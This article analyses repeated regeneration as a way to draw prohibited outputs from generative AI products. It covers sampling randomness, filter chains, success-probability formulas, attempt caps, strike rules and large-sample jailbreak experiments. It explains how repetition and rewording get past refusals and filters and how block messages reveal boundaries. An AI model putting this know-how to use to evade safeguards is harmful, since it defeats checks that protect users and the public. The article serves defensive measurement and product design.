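# Repeated Regeneration as a Way to Probe Generative AI, and How Products Respond

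## How regeneration works and what checks an output passes

Generative AI products produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request, usually a written one called a prompt. Most also let the user regenerate, which means asking the model for another output for the same request or a slightly changed one. People mostly do this for ordinary reasons, such as a picture that came out too dark or a summary that left out the main point.

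Companies prohibit some content, such as sexual images of real people, and build checks to stop their products from delivering it. Those checks do not always give the same result twice, so a user who is refused can also use regeneration to try again in the hope of a different outcome. Here, an attempt is one request followed by one output or one refusal. Probing means repeating attempts to obtain content that the product prohibits, while ordinary exploration means repeating them to get a better, different or corrected output that the product permits.

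Anyone who runs or studies such a product faces three questions: how repetition finds prohibited content, how a company can recognise probing when ordinary users press the same buttons, and which designs reduce misuse and how much they burden ordinary users. The answers depend on which steps of the process involve chance.

### Why the same request gives different outputs

A language model writes in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a probability for each token that could come next, and the software around it picks one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Greedy text tends to be bland and repetitive, so most chat products instead sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A different draw early in a reply changes the probabilities of everything after it, so two replies to the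 same request can differ within a few words. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture, so new noise gives a new picture.

Temperature controls how much chance matters in sampling. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose a model gives 90% to a token that opens a refusal and 10% to a token that opens an answer. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities stay the same. At 2 they become 75% and 25%, and at 0.5 they become roughly 99% and 1%. At 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

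A model samples its refusals like any other text, so temperature affects them too. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts, first with greedy decoding and then by sampling at a very high temperature of 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the refusals under greedy decoding persisted at the higher temperature, and about 84% did in the least stable model. The lost refusals somewhat overstate the danger, because incoherent replies also counted as lost refusals.

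The other setting is the seed, the starting number for the fixed procedure a computer uses to produce "random" numbers. The same seed with the same settings should reproduce the same output, and a retry normally uses a new seed. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models at four temperatures, with five seeds at each temperature. Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At a temperature of 1.0, between 13% and 24% of prompts, depending on the model, received different labels under different seeds. At a temperature of 0, where the seed should make no difference, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen attributes this remaining variation to tiny differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic and to inconsistency in the labelling model.

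A changed label doesn't necessarily mean the model produced a prohibited output, because it may only mark a shift from refusal to a hedged partial answer. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Nearly nine in ten of them fell below Larsen's stability threshold, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm did. Chance affects the outcome most where the model's training left the boundary between allowed and prohibited requests unclear.

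### Forms of regeneration

The simplest form of regeneration is a retry button, which sends the same request again and samples a new output from the same probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by sending harmful requests to models thousands of times without changing the wording or settings. They distinguish between safety tests that vary the inputs and tests that examine the whole range of outputs a single input can produce. Most safety tests vary the inputs and take only one or a few outputs from each.

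Editing the prompt gives the user a new draw and also changes the probabilities behind it. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could shift the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude.

Image products also let users ask for variations on an existing picture and edit a picture over several rounds. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertised more reliable editing across multiple turns and reported usage of more than 3 billion images a week. By November, *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put the figure at 4 billion. OpenAI does not break out how many of those images were second or later tries, but it designed the product expecting users to make them.

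Some products also return several outputs per request. If one click produces four pictures, the user gets four attempts, but a limit that counts clicks would record only one.

### The chain of checks

An image request to ChatGPT illustrates the checks an output may pass. The description here comes from the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document OpenAI published in September 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists a card for Images 2.6.

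A prompt filter checks the request before the system generates anything. OpenAI has two layers of prompt filtering. First, checks based on a language model refuse requests that break company policy. A separate monitor, a model trained to reason about a prompt's intent, then examines all text and images sent to the image generator and can stop the process.

Next, in most chat products, the model that converses with the user may refuse the request. After generation, an output filter checks the result before the user sees it. In Images 2.5, the same monitor does this and blocks any picture it judges to violate policy. The fourth element is the account record. For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers who look at conversations afterwards, and it suspends some accounts where it detects continuing misuse.

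Other products follow the same outline but use different checks. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI checks the prompt, the output frames and transcripts of the audio. Microsoft filters text with classification models, separate from the language model, that sort content into four categories (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity. According to *Safety settings*, Google's guide for Gemini developers, the adjustable filters are off by default from Gemini 2.5 onwards. A developer who keeps the defaults relies on the model's own behaviour and on built-in blocks for core harms such as content that endangers children.

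The share of prompts that each layer handles varies with the type of content. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 on prompts designed to produce violations. With the larger of the two models, 77.0% of prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in a prohibited image that would have reached the user. For sexual content, only 10.4% led to a safe image and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. For political content, the proportions were almost reversed. OpenAI warns that the prompts are much harder than normal traffic. The test also counts each prompt only once, so it doesn't measure the effect of repeated attempts.

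Adding a safety layer can make a system refuse more permitted requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports a test of an earlier image generator in which prompt and output blocking alone kept 95.5% of results within policy. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised that to 97.1%, but the share of permitted requests that the system did not refuse fell from 94.1% to 85.6%.

### Which steps chance can change

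The per-attempt probability is the chance that a single attempt yields a prohibited output. It is the product of three probabilities: that the request passes the prompt filter, that the model then produces prohibited content, and that the output filter misses it. If the request always passes the prompt filter, the model produces prohibited content 2% of the time, and the output filter misses one prohibited output in ten, the per-attempt probability is 1 × 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 500. Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one prohibited output unless one of the three factors is zero.

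For the prompt filter, the factor is often either zero or one, because a conventional classifier gives the same text the same score every time. Retrying doesn't help against such a filter; only a changed request can get a different verdict. A language model used as a filter can be less consistent. Larsen traced at least 9 of the 81 changed labels for one model at temperature 0 to the labelling model alone. In April 2026 OpenAI described the first check on Images 2.0 as a set of safety classifiers, and by September it described the equivalent step in Images 2.5 as checks based on a language model. OpenAI does not disclose whether its checks give a fixed answer to a fixed request.

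Of the checks an output passes, chance affects the model's own refusal most. Luo and Gowda (2026) note in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* that a model may refuse a harmful request in one generation and comply in another. Companies could remove much of this chance with a method that Howard and colleagues propose. The system first generates the opening of the greedy reply. If that opening is a refusal, the system completes and returns it; otherwise it discards the draft and samples as usual. At a temperature of 2.0, this raised the share of refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3%, and it added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical waiting time for other requests. The method protects only the refusals that greedy decoding would have produced, and an edited request gets a new greedy reply.

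An output filter that always gives the same verdict on the same output can still give different verdicts when a user repeats a request, because it receives a different text or picture each time. One of these may score on the wrong side of the filter's threshold.

The account record is not random and grows with every attempt, so a company that uses it can treat the fiftieth attempt differently from the first. Some products also store a refusal and apply it again when the same request returns. Attempts may depend on each other even within one conversation. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2025) documented a safety state that persists through a conversation in ChatGPT's web interface, then running GPT-5.1. This is one author's study of one interface, but it is a reason for caution about any calculation that treats attempts as independent draws.

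### What a block tells the user

How much a refusal reveals depends on which step blocked the request and what message the product shows. Under Google's *Safety and content filters*, the rules for its cloud service, a developer whose prompt is blocked receives a single reason code, which may be as vague as "other". If the response is blocked instead, the developer receives probability and severity scores for each of four harm categories, with a mark on the category that triggered the block. The developer then knows that the prompt got through, which rule the output broke and by what margin.

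The other Gemini interface, which the *Safety settings* guide covers, reveals less. One error code, "safety", covers both blocked requests and blocked responses, so the user cannot tell from the code which was blocked. Three other codes identify the request as the problem. The example message for a "safety" error ends, "Please modify your input and retry." That is sensible advice for a developer whose harmless request tripped a filter, but it also encourages a person who is probing to continue. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service separates the two cases, returning either an error on the call or a reply that gives "content_filter" as the reason it stopped.

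These signals go first to developers, who decide how much of them end users see. At both levels, detailed feedback helps an honest user fix a misunderstanding, but it also helps a persistent one learn where the boundary is.

### What separates probing from other behaviour

A retry after a refusal does not by itself show probing. In OpenAI's 2025 figures, the fullest set of safeguards refused about one permitted request in seven, and a user refused by mistake has good reason to ask again. Probing differs from ordinary exploration in the content sought, but the buttons used and even the number of attempts may be the same. A novelist who regenerates a violent scene six times may want better prose or gore that the rules prohibit. A company has to infer which from the requests, the outputs and the account's history.

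Probing by repetition also differs from splitting a task, in which a user divides a forbidden project into parts that look harmless, requests each part separately and assembles them elsewhere. Splitting depends little on chance, since the model would probably answer each part the first time, and an output filter has nothing to block because no single output breaks a rule. Repetition succeeds only when one output is itself prohibited, and it leaves a run of near-duplicate requests, often with refusals among them. A detector that counts near-duplicates could therefore catch repetition but miss splitting.

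## The mathematics of repeated attempts and attempt limits

A small chance of a prohibited output grows with repetition. The growth follows a simple formula if every attempt has the same per-attempt probability, p, and no attempt affects another. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Success within N attempts is the chance that at least one of them yields a prohibited output, which is everything else:

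success within N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001, the formula gives the chance of at least one success as about 1% for 10 attempts, 9.5% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. At first the chance grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, because two successes in one short run are very unlikely. Later attempts add less because more runs already contain a success.

When p is small and the number of attempts is 1/p, the average number of successes is exactly one, but the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Angell and colleagues overlook this difference in a footnote about a model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They treat the chance of at least one harmful output a day as 1. The average is one a day, but some days have two or three and about 37% have none. The slip matters little for a company of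 that size, because the chance of at least one harmful output over a week is 99.9%.

If a better output filter halves p, a user needs roughly twice as many attempts for the same chance of success. In the earlier example of a chain of checks, p was one in 500, so a user would succeed within 100 attempts about 18% of the time. If the company halves the share of prohibited outputs that the output filter misses, p falls to one in 1,000 and the chance of success within 100 attempts falls to 9.5%.

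A tester can use the formula in reverse. Suppose 100 attempts at a request produce nothing prohibited. A request with a 3% chance per attempt would still pass that test about one time in twenty, so the result does little to rule out probabilities below 3%. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, takes up this problem with harmful requests that a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, never answered in 100 tries. It separates those the model answered at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answered.

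### Why measured curves rise more slowly

Experiments usually report success within N attempts as the share of test requests that yielded at least one prohibited output. That share rises more slowly than the formula predicts from the average per-attempt probability, because p differs between requests.

Suppose half the requests in a test set have an 18% chance of succeeding on each attempt and the other half have no chance, for an average of 9%. If every request had a 9% chance, 61% would succeed within 10 attempts and practically all within 100. In the mixed set, 43% succeed within 10 attempts and 50% within 100, because repeated successes on the same request count only once and more attempts don't help the requests that have no chance.

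Real test sets contain prompts with a range of success probabilities, and the resulting curve puzzled researchers for a while. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines a pattern that two other groups had found separately, one with maths problems and one with harmful requests. In both cases, the gap between the success rate and 100% shrank as a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in attempts removed about the same fraction of the gap. The basic formula predicts an exponential decline, in which each additional attempt removes the same fraction, so the gap shrinks far faster in the long run.

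Schaeffer and colleagues first checked whether the basic formula held for individual requests, testing seven small open models on 128 maths problems and seven other models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, on 159 harmful requests. For each problem and each request, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, and the power law appeared only in the average.

They then proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests with per-attempt success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. Requests with high probabilities succeed early, so those still failing have ever smaller probabilities. If the test set has enough of these at every level of difficulty, the average declines slowly even though each request's own curve falls quickly.

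The exception in the data, a small open model from Meta called Llama 3 8B, fits the explanation. The failure rate of attacks on it fell faster than any power law. Every harmful request succeeded within the sampling budget, so the test set contained no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

Schaeffer and colleagues tentatively suggest that the distribution has this shape so often because people who build benchmarks deliberately include a range of difficulty, and because striking patterns such as power laws attract more research attention than untidy ones. If either explanation is right, the power law is partly a product of how researchers choose test questions, and requests from real users might follow a different curve.

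### The Beta mixture and its scaling law

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a forecasting method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the per-attempt probabilities in a test set follow a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average probability is α/(α+β), and when α is small, many requests have probabilities very close to zero.

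Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4 in simulations, and these example values do not describe any particular model. They give an average per-attempt probability of 9.1%, but few requests are near that average. About half have a probability below 4%, including 12% that are below 0.1%, and about 11% have a probability above 25%.

To find the average failure rate, one averages (1 − p)^N over the whole distribution. This gives an exact result:

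share of requests that fail N times = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions; for whole numbers, Γ(n) = (n−1)!, so Γ(4) = 6. When N is large, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), which leads to the scaling law:

success within N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

For the example values, the first bracket is about 1.69. The approximation is poor for short runs. It gives 33% at 10 attempts, where the exact answer is 41%, and a meaningless negative number at one attempt. Feng and colleagues correct for small N by replacing N with N + β + (α−1)/2, which gives 41% at 10 attempts, 74% at 100 and 89% at 1,000.

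The table compares this mixture with two simpler cases in which every request has the same probability. The last column gives, for the mixture, the average chance that the next attempt succeeds after all earlier ones have failed.

| Attempts | Every request at 0.1% | Every request at 9.1% | Beta mixture averaging 9.1% | Next attempt, after that many failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
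| 10 | 1.0% | 61% | 41% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 74% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 89% | 0.04% |

The last column explains the flattening. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α+β+n), which falls as n grows. Each request's own chance stays the same, but a request that has failed 100 times is probably one whose chance was low from the beginning. To succeed on 95% of the requests, a user would need about 6,600 attempts per request under the mixture, but only 32 if every request had the same 9.1% chance.

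The higher α is, the faster success rises with repeated attempts. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the remaining failures by 10^(−α), which leaves about 71% of them when α = 0.15, about 40% when α = 0.4, and 10% when α = 1. When α is low, some requests keep failing even after many attempts. One passage in the paper mistakenly associates a small α with rapid growth, which contradicts the formulas beside it.

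Since α describes how an attack's success rate grows with repeated attempts, not its success rate at the first attempt, testing each request only once can rank attacks wrongly. Feng and colleagues compared two automated attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. One had a lower success rate at the first attempt but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

### Blocked requests and mixed traffic

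Under a pure Beta mixture, every request eventually succeeds because none has a success probability of exactly zero. Real products do block some requests every time, so Feng and colleagues extend the model by setting aside a fixed share of requests that never succeed, which caps the success rate below 100%. If a product always blocked 30% of the requests in the example above, the success rate within 1,000 attempts would fall from 89% to 63%, and more attempts could not raise it above 70%. Levi's *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), which also used a Beta distribution to describe repeated sampling, had earlier included a similar cap.

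An output filter that misses a fixed share of prohibited outputs has a weaker effect than always blocking some requests, which puts a ceiling on the success curve. If the filter stops nine in ten prohibited outputs, whatever the request, every per-attempt probability falls to a tenth of what it was, and 1,000 attempts become roughly equivalent to 100 without the filter. This moves the curve to the right, but success within 1,000 attempts falls only from 89% to about 74%.

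The same reasoning applies to sessions that mix probing with ordinary use. If only one attempt in ten aims at a prohibited output, the scaling law applies to N/10 attempts. Feng and colleagues also consider a stream in which each harmful attempt concerns a different, randomly chosen request, which resembles the total traffic of a large service more than the behavior of one persistent user. The differences between requests average out, and the basic formula applies with p equal to the average probability. In the example, ten such attempts yield at least one prohibited output 61% of the time, against 41% for ten attempts at one request. A company therefore needs one curve to estimate how often its product generates a prohibited output anywhere in its traffic and another to estimate how often a determined user obtains one.

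### How well small tests predict long runs

The scaling law is useful mainly because long tests are expensive. To estimate the success rate after 1,000 attempts, a tester can make 100 attempts per request, count the successes, fit α and β to the counts, and extrapolate.

Putting each request's observed success rate into the basic formula systematically underestimates the risk. A request with a true per-attempt probability of 0.3% produces no success in 100 attempts about 74% of the time. The tester then records a probability of zero and predicts that the request will never succeed, although it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Fitting a distribution avoids this because it treats zero successes as evidence that the probability is low, not that it is zero.

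Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They used all 12 combinations of three automated attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automated judges that decide whether a reply counts as harmful. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curve. They then used a random 100 of those attempts to predict success within 1,000 attempts.

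Across the 12 combinations, the predictions missed the true figure by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one combination, the true figure was 75.2%, the prediction was 74.3% and the obvious method gave 63.4%. The worst prediction was 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%, but the obvious method gave only 67.0% for that combination.

The paper's introduction gives the average error as 1.25 points, but the 12 individual results average 1.66, so 1.25 is probably left over from an earlier draft. Both numbers are still in the latest version, which Feng and colleagues posted on 8 February 2026. Another passage gives 1.8 against 9.4 for the same number of test attempts and the same target. The paper's method therefore appears to be five to seven times as accurate as the obvious one, depending on which passage is right.

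Very small tests also worked in at least some cases. With 10 attempts per request, the method predicted a 93.1% success rate within 50 attempts, and the true rate was 93.3%. The method also predicted how many attempts it would take for 95% of requests to succeed. For three combinations, it predicted about 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. When the total number of attempts is limited, simulations favoured spreading them over many requests. With 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most stable with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

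The Beta assumption fit the data fairly well. Nine of the 12 combinations passed a statistical test of fit, one was marginal and two failed. The poor fits had more requests that almost never or almost always succeeded than a Beta distribution predicts. The fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, which includes the example value of 0.4. When the method was wrong, it more often underestimated risk than overestimated it, which is the worse error for a company deciding whether a product is safe.

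Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had fitted this distribution a few months before Feng and colleagues, on maths and coding problems as well as harmful requests. Their paper, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also shows why the common method of fitting a straight line to the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes and extending it goes wrong. The points on that line all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and the early part of a curve may not yet show its eventual slope. In their tests, the extended line often predicted success rates above 100%.

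Both methods become less certain the further they extrapolate. With 10,000 samples per request, Kazdan and colleagues could not measure probabilities below one in 10,000, and they note that AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts. Large numbers of attempts matter because Angell and colleagues found that some requests produced a harmful output only after thousands of draws.

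### What the independence assumption leaves out

Every formula so far assumes that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues state that this excludes methods in which an attempt depends on earlier results, such as adaptive attacks. A person who reads a refusal and changes the request accordingly may do much better than the formulas predict. Feng and colleagues tested an automated method that produced a new version of the request for each attempt without using the earlier replies. Their figures therefore do not show the effect of learning from refusals, or of pressing a retry button that resends the same request.

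Products can also make attempts depend on each other in ways that hurt the prober. A lasting safety state like the one DeVilling observed may give later attempts a lower chance of success than the first. A persistent refusal lowers that chance to zero for as long as the product recognises the request. An account record does not change the chance of success but can end the run of attempts. Feng and colleagues queried the models directly, without added instructions, so their experiments included none of these measures.

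Errors by the judge are a less visible problem. Feng and colleagues treat the judge as part of each attempt, so a harmless reply wrongly labeled as harmful counts as a success, and these errors accumulate over many attempts. If a judge mislabeled one harmless reply in 1,000, 63% of requests would be counted as successes within 1,000 attempts, even if the model never produced anything harmful. In their experiments, one attack on Llama 3.1 8B had a success rate within 1,000 attempts of 97.6% according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other.

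### What a cap on attempts achieves

The curves also show how much a company gains by limiting attempts. The calculations from here on are illustrative and use round numbers that no study or company reported.

A cap works best against outputs that are rare for every request. With p = 0.001, cutting the number of attempts from 100 to 10 reduces the chance of success from 9.5% to 1%. Under the Beta mixture, the same cut reduces it only from 74% to 41%, because the requests with the highest per-attempt probability succeed in the first few attempts. A cap can't stop those, so the company has to lower that probability.

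The chance of success also depends on whether the cap resets. A limit of 10 attempts a day allows 300 in a month, and with p = 0.001 the chance of at least one success over the month is 26%. A daily limit slows a prober down, but only a limit on total attempts, or on attempts at the same request, caps the chance of success.

### What a strike rule achieves

A strike is a recorded violation that counts towards a warning or suspension. Strikes limit probers more selectively than a cap, since they depend on what users do as well as how often they do it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, is caught with probability d, and otherwise has no effect. If the account is suspended at the first strike, a prober who keeps trying has an s/(s+d) chance of succeeding before being suspended. Attempts with no effect don't change this chance because they only prolong the process.

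If the company suspends accounts at the k-th strike, the prober fails only when the first k decisive attempts are all catches. The chance of success is therefore:

1 − (d/(s+d))^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability s = 0.001 and draws a strike with probability d = 0.05, a prober has about a 2% chance of success under a one-strike limit and about 6% under a three-strike limit. Without strikes, 1,000 attempts would give a 63% chance. The limit works even though 95% of attempts go undetected, because a prober needs many attempts and risks a strike on each one. A prober gets 20 attempts per strike on average, and each attempt adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success.

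The prober's chance of success depends on the ratio of s to d, so strikes do little to stop requests that succeed easily. A strike rule is therefore a useful supplement to a low per-attempt probability but a poor substitute for one. With d still at 5% and s at 9%, the prober's chance is 64% with one strike and 95% with three. Averaged over the Beta mixture, the chances are about 43% and 65%.

### What strikes cost ordinary users

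Detectors also flag people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a product wrongly records a strike on 1% of an ordinary user's regenerations. At two regenerations a day, the chance of at least three strikes is about 0.03% after a week and about 88% after 500 regenerations, or roughly eight months. The chance rises because strikes accumulate, even though the detector's accuracy stays the same.

Strikes that never expire therefore end up measuring how much a person uses the product. With a false positive rate of 1%, an ordinary user collects a third strike after 300 regenerations on average. Raising the threshold only postpones the problem, and letting strikes expire has a drawback too. The table uses the same 1% false positive rate, with s = 0.001 and d = 0.05 as before. In the last row, the product deletes all strikes at the end of each week, and both the prober and the ordinary user make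 14 attempts a week.

| Account suspended at | Prober succeeds before suspension | Ordinary user suspended within 14 regenerations | Ordinary user suspended within 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 strike, permanent | 2% | 13% | 99% |
| 3 strikes, permanent | 6% | 0.03% | 88% |
| 13 strikes, permanent | 23% | almost 0% | 0.2% |
| 3 strikes, deleted weekly | about 32% | 0.03% | 1.2% |

Raising the limit from one permanent strike to three increases the prober's chance of success only from 2% to 6%, while almost eliminating a new user's risk of suspension in the first week. Protecting long-term users increases the prober's chance more. A threshold of 13 strikes protects them for 500 regenerations, but by 1,000 about one ordinary user in five would have lost the account. Deleting strikes weekly protects people however long they stay, but it gives a slow prober about a one-in-three chance of success,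 although the run would last about five months on average.

A company could avoid some of this by judging strikes against the number of attempts instead of just counting them. The prober in this example collects strikes five times as fast as the ordinary user, but the two rates are easy to tell apart only over a long period. A prober who makes 500 attempts while the company gathers evidence has a 39% chance of success. For rare but serious content, such as sexual images of children, a company may reasonably prefer a quick suspension with a good appeal process over waiting for certainty.

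The single false positive rate of 1% hides variation among users, just as a single p hid variation among requests. Someone who asks for holiday cards may almost never trigger a filter, while a nurse who asks about wounds or a crime writer may do so often. Suppose 90% of users have a false positive rate of 0.2% and the other 10% have a rate of 8.2%, which still averages 1%. A limit of three permanent strikes would then suspend about 17% of all users within 500 regenerations, compared with 88% if everyone had the 1% rate. But it would suspend practically everyone in the smaller group, including about one in ten of that group within the first 14 regenerations. A company that knows only its average false positive rate could miss this. Deleting old strikes would also help these users much less than it helps everyone else, because they can collect three strikes in a week.

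## Experiments that sample models many times

In 2020, researchers studying toxic language began sampling 25 outputs per prompt and scoring a model by the worst of them. Researchers testing image generators later adopted the method. In 2024, Hughes, Price and colleagues used a method called best-of-N and found that success rates against leading commercial models kept rising as the number of attempts increased into the thousands.

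Worst-of-k scoring, where k is the number of outputs, suits tests of what a persistent user can obtain, because such a user needs only one success. But the results depend heavily on k. If each output has a one-in-1,000 chance of being prohibited, a test with 25 outputs has about a 2.5% chance of producing a prohibited one, while a test with 10,000 outputs almost always produces one. Readers therefore need to know k to compare published rates.

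### Ten thousand replies to each request

Angell and colleagues ran the clearest test of plain repetition. They sent 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of harmful requests, unaltered to five open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine their behaviour) anyone can download. Each model gave one greedy reply to each request and then 10,000 sampled replies at a temperature of 1.0, about 3.1 million replies per model. A small language model trained as a judge graded every reply on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a grade of 0.75 or more as harmful.

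The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply. The column for 100 replies covers only three of the models and a subset of 100 requests.

| Model | Developer | One greedy reply | 100 sampled replies | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta | 16.6% | – | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 1.6% | 11% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | 1.6% | 17% | 63.9% |
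| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 1.0% | 5% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Allen Institute for AI | 0.3% | – | 17.9% |

Olmo 3 gave a harmful reply to one of 313 requests under greedy decoding, and to 56 after 10,000 samples. Some of the increase in each row comes from the switch to random sampling, which would change a few refusals even in a single reply. But most comes from repetition, since the shares at 100 replies are still far below those at 10,000.

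The ranking of the models also changes with the number of replies sampled. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B tie under greedy decoding. Qwen looks worse within 100 replies, and Llama looks worse only after about 1,000. By 10,000 replies, Llama has given a harmful reply to ten percentage points more of the requests. Angell and colleagues warn that even safety tests with hundreds of samples per request are probably too small. A company might reasonably pick Llama for a product that allows ten attempts, but for a product with no limit it should compare the models at the largest number of replies tested.

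Rewording raised the rates further. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times with roughly the same meaning, then picked the rewording with the highest estimated probability of a harmful reply. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply in 100 attempts rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. These figures overstate what a user could do in 100 attempts without knowing which rewording to pick. The researchers chose each one after generating about 500 outputs for every rewording, with direct access to the models' weights.

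### Estimating rare outputs with fewer replies

Sampling 10,000 replies per request is too much for routine testing, and it still isn't enough to measure the rarest outputs reliably. If ten of the 10,000 replies are harmful, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

The alternative that Angell and colleagues propose is importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They build a less safe version of the model that produces harmful replies often, generate replies from that version, and then correct for the change. The correction gives each harmful reply a weight, equal to the probability of that reply under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe version:

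estimated probability = average over all replies of (1 if harmful, 0 if not) × (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the less safe version)

Suppose the less safe version gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of those replies. Among 500 replies from the less safe version, about 50 are harmful, and each counts for 0.001. Averaging over all 500 gives an estimated rate of one harmful reply in 10,000 for the original model. With 500 replies from the original model itself, a tester would usually see no harmful reply and learn almost nothing about the rate.

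In the experiments, these estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They also worked for two other rare faults, flattery and invented facts, in replies to harmless but leading questions. The agreement doesn't show that the judge was accurate, though, because the same judge graded both sets of replies. Some estimates are also too small to check directly, such as the estimated chance of about five in a trillion that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to one request.

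Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights. A developer can use it on its own model before release, but an outside tester of a closed product has to send requests and count the results, or forecast from a small sample using a method like the one Feng and colleagues developed.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the most dangerous request a model would receive after release. The calculation has the same form as the one for repeated attempts. If a random request has probability F of staying below some level of danger, then n requests all stay below it with probability F^n, and at least one exceeds it with probability 1 − F^n. They estimated F from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and found that the forecast fitted the other 70% well. This was an easy test because all 7,725 were rewordings of the same 309 requests, so a random split puts versions of practically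 every request in both groups. Real users would ask about subjects that the test set did not contain.

### How much judge error could explain

Judge errors accumulate with repetition, so a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would by itself produce a figure of about 63% in this test, almost exactly the figure for Qwen 2.5 7B. Angell and colleagues list the fallibility of language model judges among their study's limitations, but they give no false positive rate for their own judge.

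The results for Olmo 3 7B put some limit on the judge's error rate, because the judge flagged at least one reply for only 17.9% of requests. Even if every flag were a mistake, its error rate on Olmo's replies would be about one in 50,000, assuming the rate was the same for every request. At that rate, the judge would mistakenly flag 18% of requests for any model. Removing these errors would lower the figure for Llama 3.1 8B from 74% to about 68%, Qwen's from 64% to about 56%, and Phi-4's from 27% to about 11%. The large increases for Llama and Qwen therefore look real under this assumption, but the smaller ones for Phi-4 and Olmo are much less certain.

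This calculation assumes a single error rate, which is its weak point. A judge probably makes few mistakes on flat refusals and more on replies that hedge, and some models may hedge more than others. The grading instructions class everything between a refusal and full help as partial assistance, which may be incomplete, vague or wrong, and a grade of 0.75 appears to be the top of that range. Some of the replies that counted as harmful may therefore have given the user little help. The headline figures also count all requests equally, though some involve serious violence and others a refund that the user has no right to.

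Testers could reduce the problem with little extra work by checking only the flagged replies a second time, because a fairly safe model produces few of them. If the second checker, human or machine, wrongly confirms one false alarm in 20, the error rate falls from one in 10,000 to one in 200,000. After 10,000 replies per request, errors would then flag about 5% of requests instead of 63%. This works only if the second checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, which is a reason to prefer a person, or at least a different model.

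### From open models to commercial products

Someone who downloads one of these models has the same conditions as the test, with no filter, no cap on attempts and no account that could be suspended. But that person can also alter the model directly, as the researchers did when they built their less safe versions, so repeated sampling adds little to the risk from open models.

The figures are a poorer guide to commercial services. Angell and colleagues tested five models that are small by current standards, with between about one billion and 14 billion parameters. The models answered one request at a time, without a separate reasoning stage. A commercial service normally adds filters and an account record, and may also give the model instructions that make refusals more stable. Any of these could greatly lower the percentages.

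A person sending one request a minute would need almost seven days without sleep to make 10,000 attempts, but less than two hours to make 100. The shares at 100 replies, between 5% and 17%, are therefore closer to what a persistent person could get from these models by hand. The shares at 10,000 reflect automated use, which a company can limit by restricting how fast an account may send requests.

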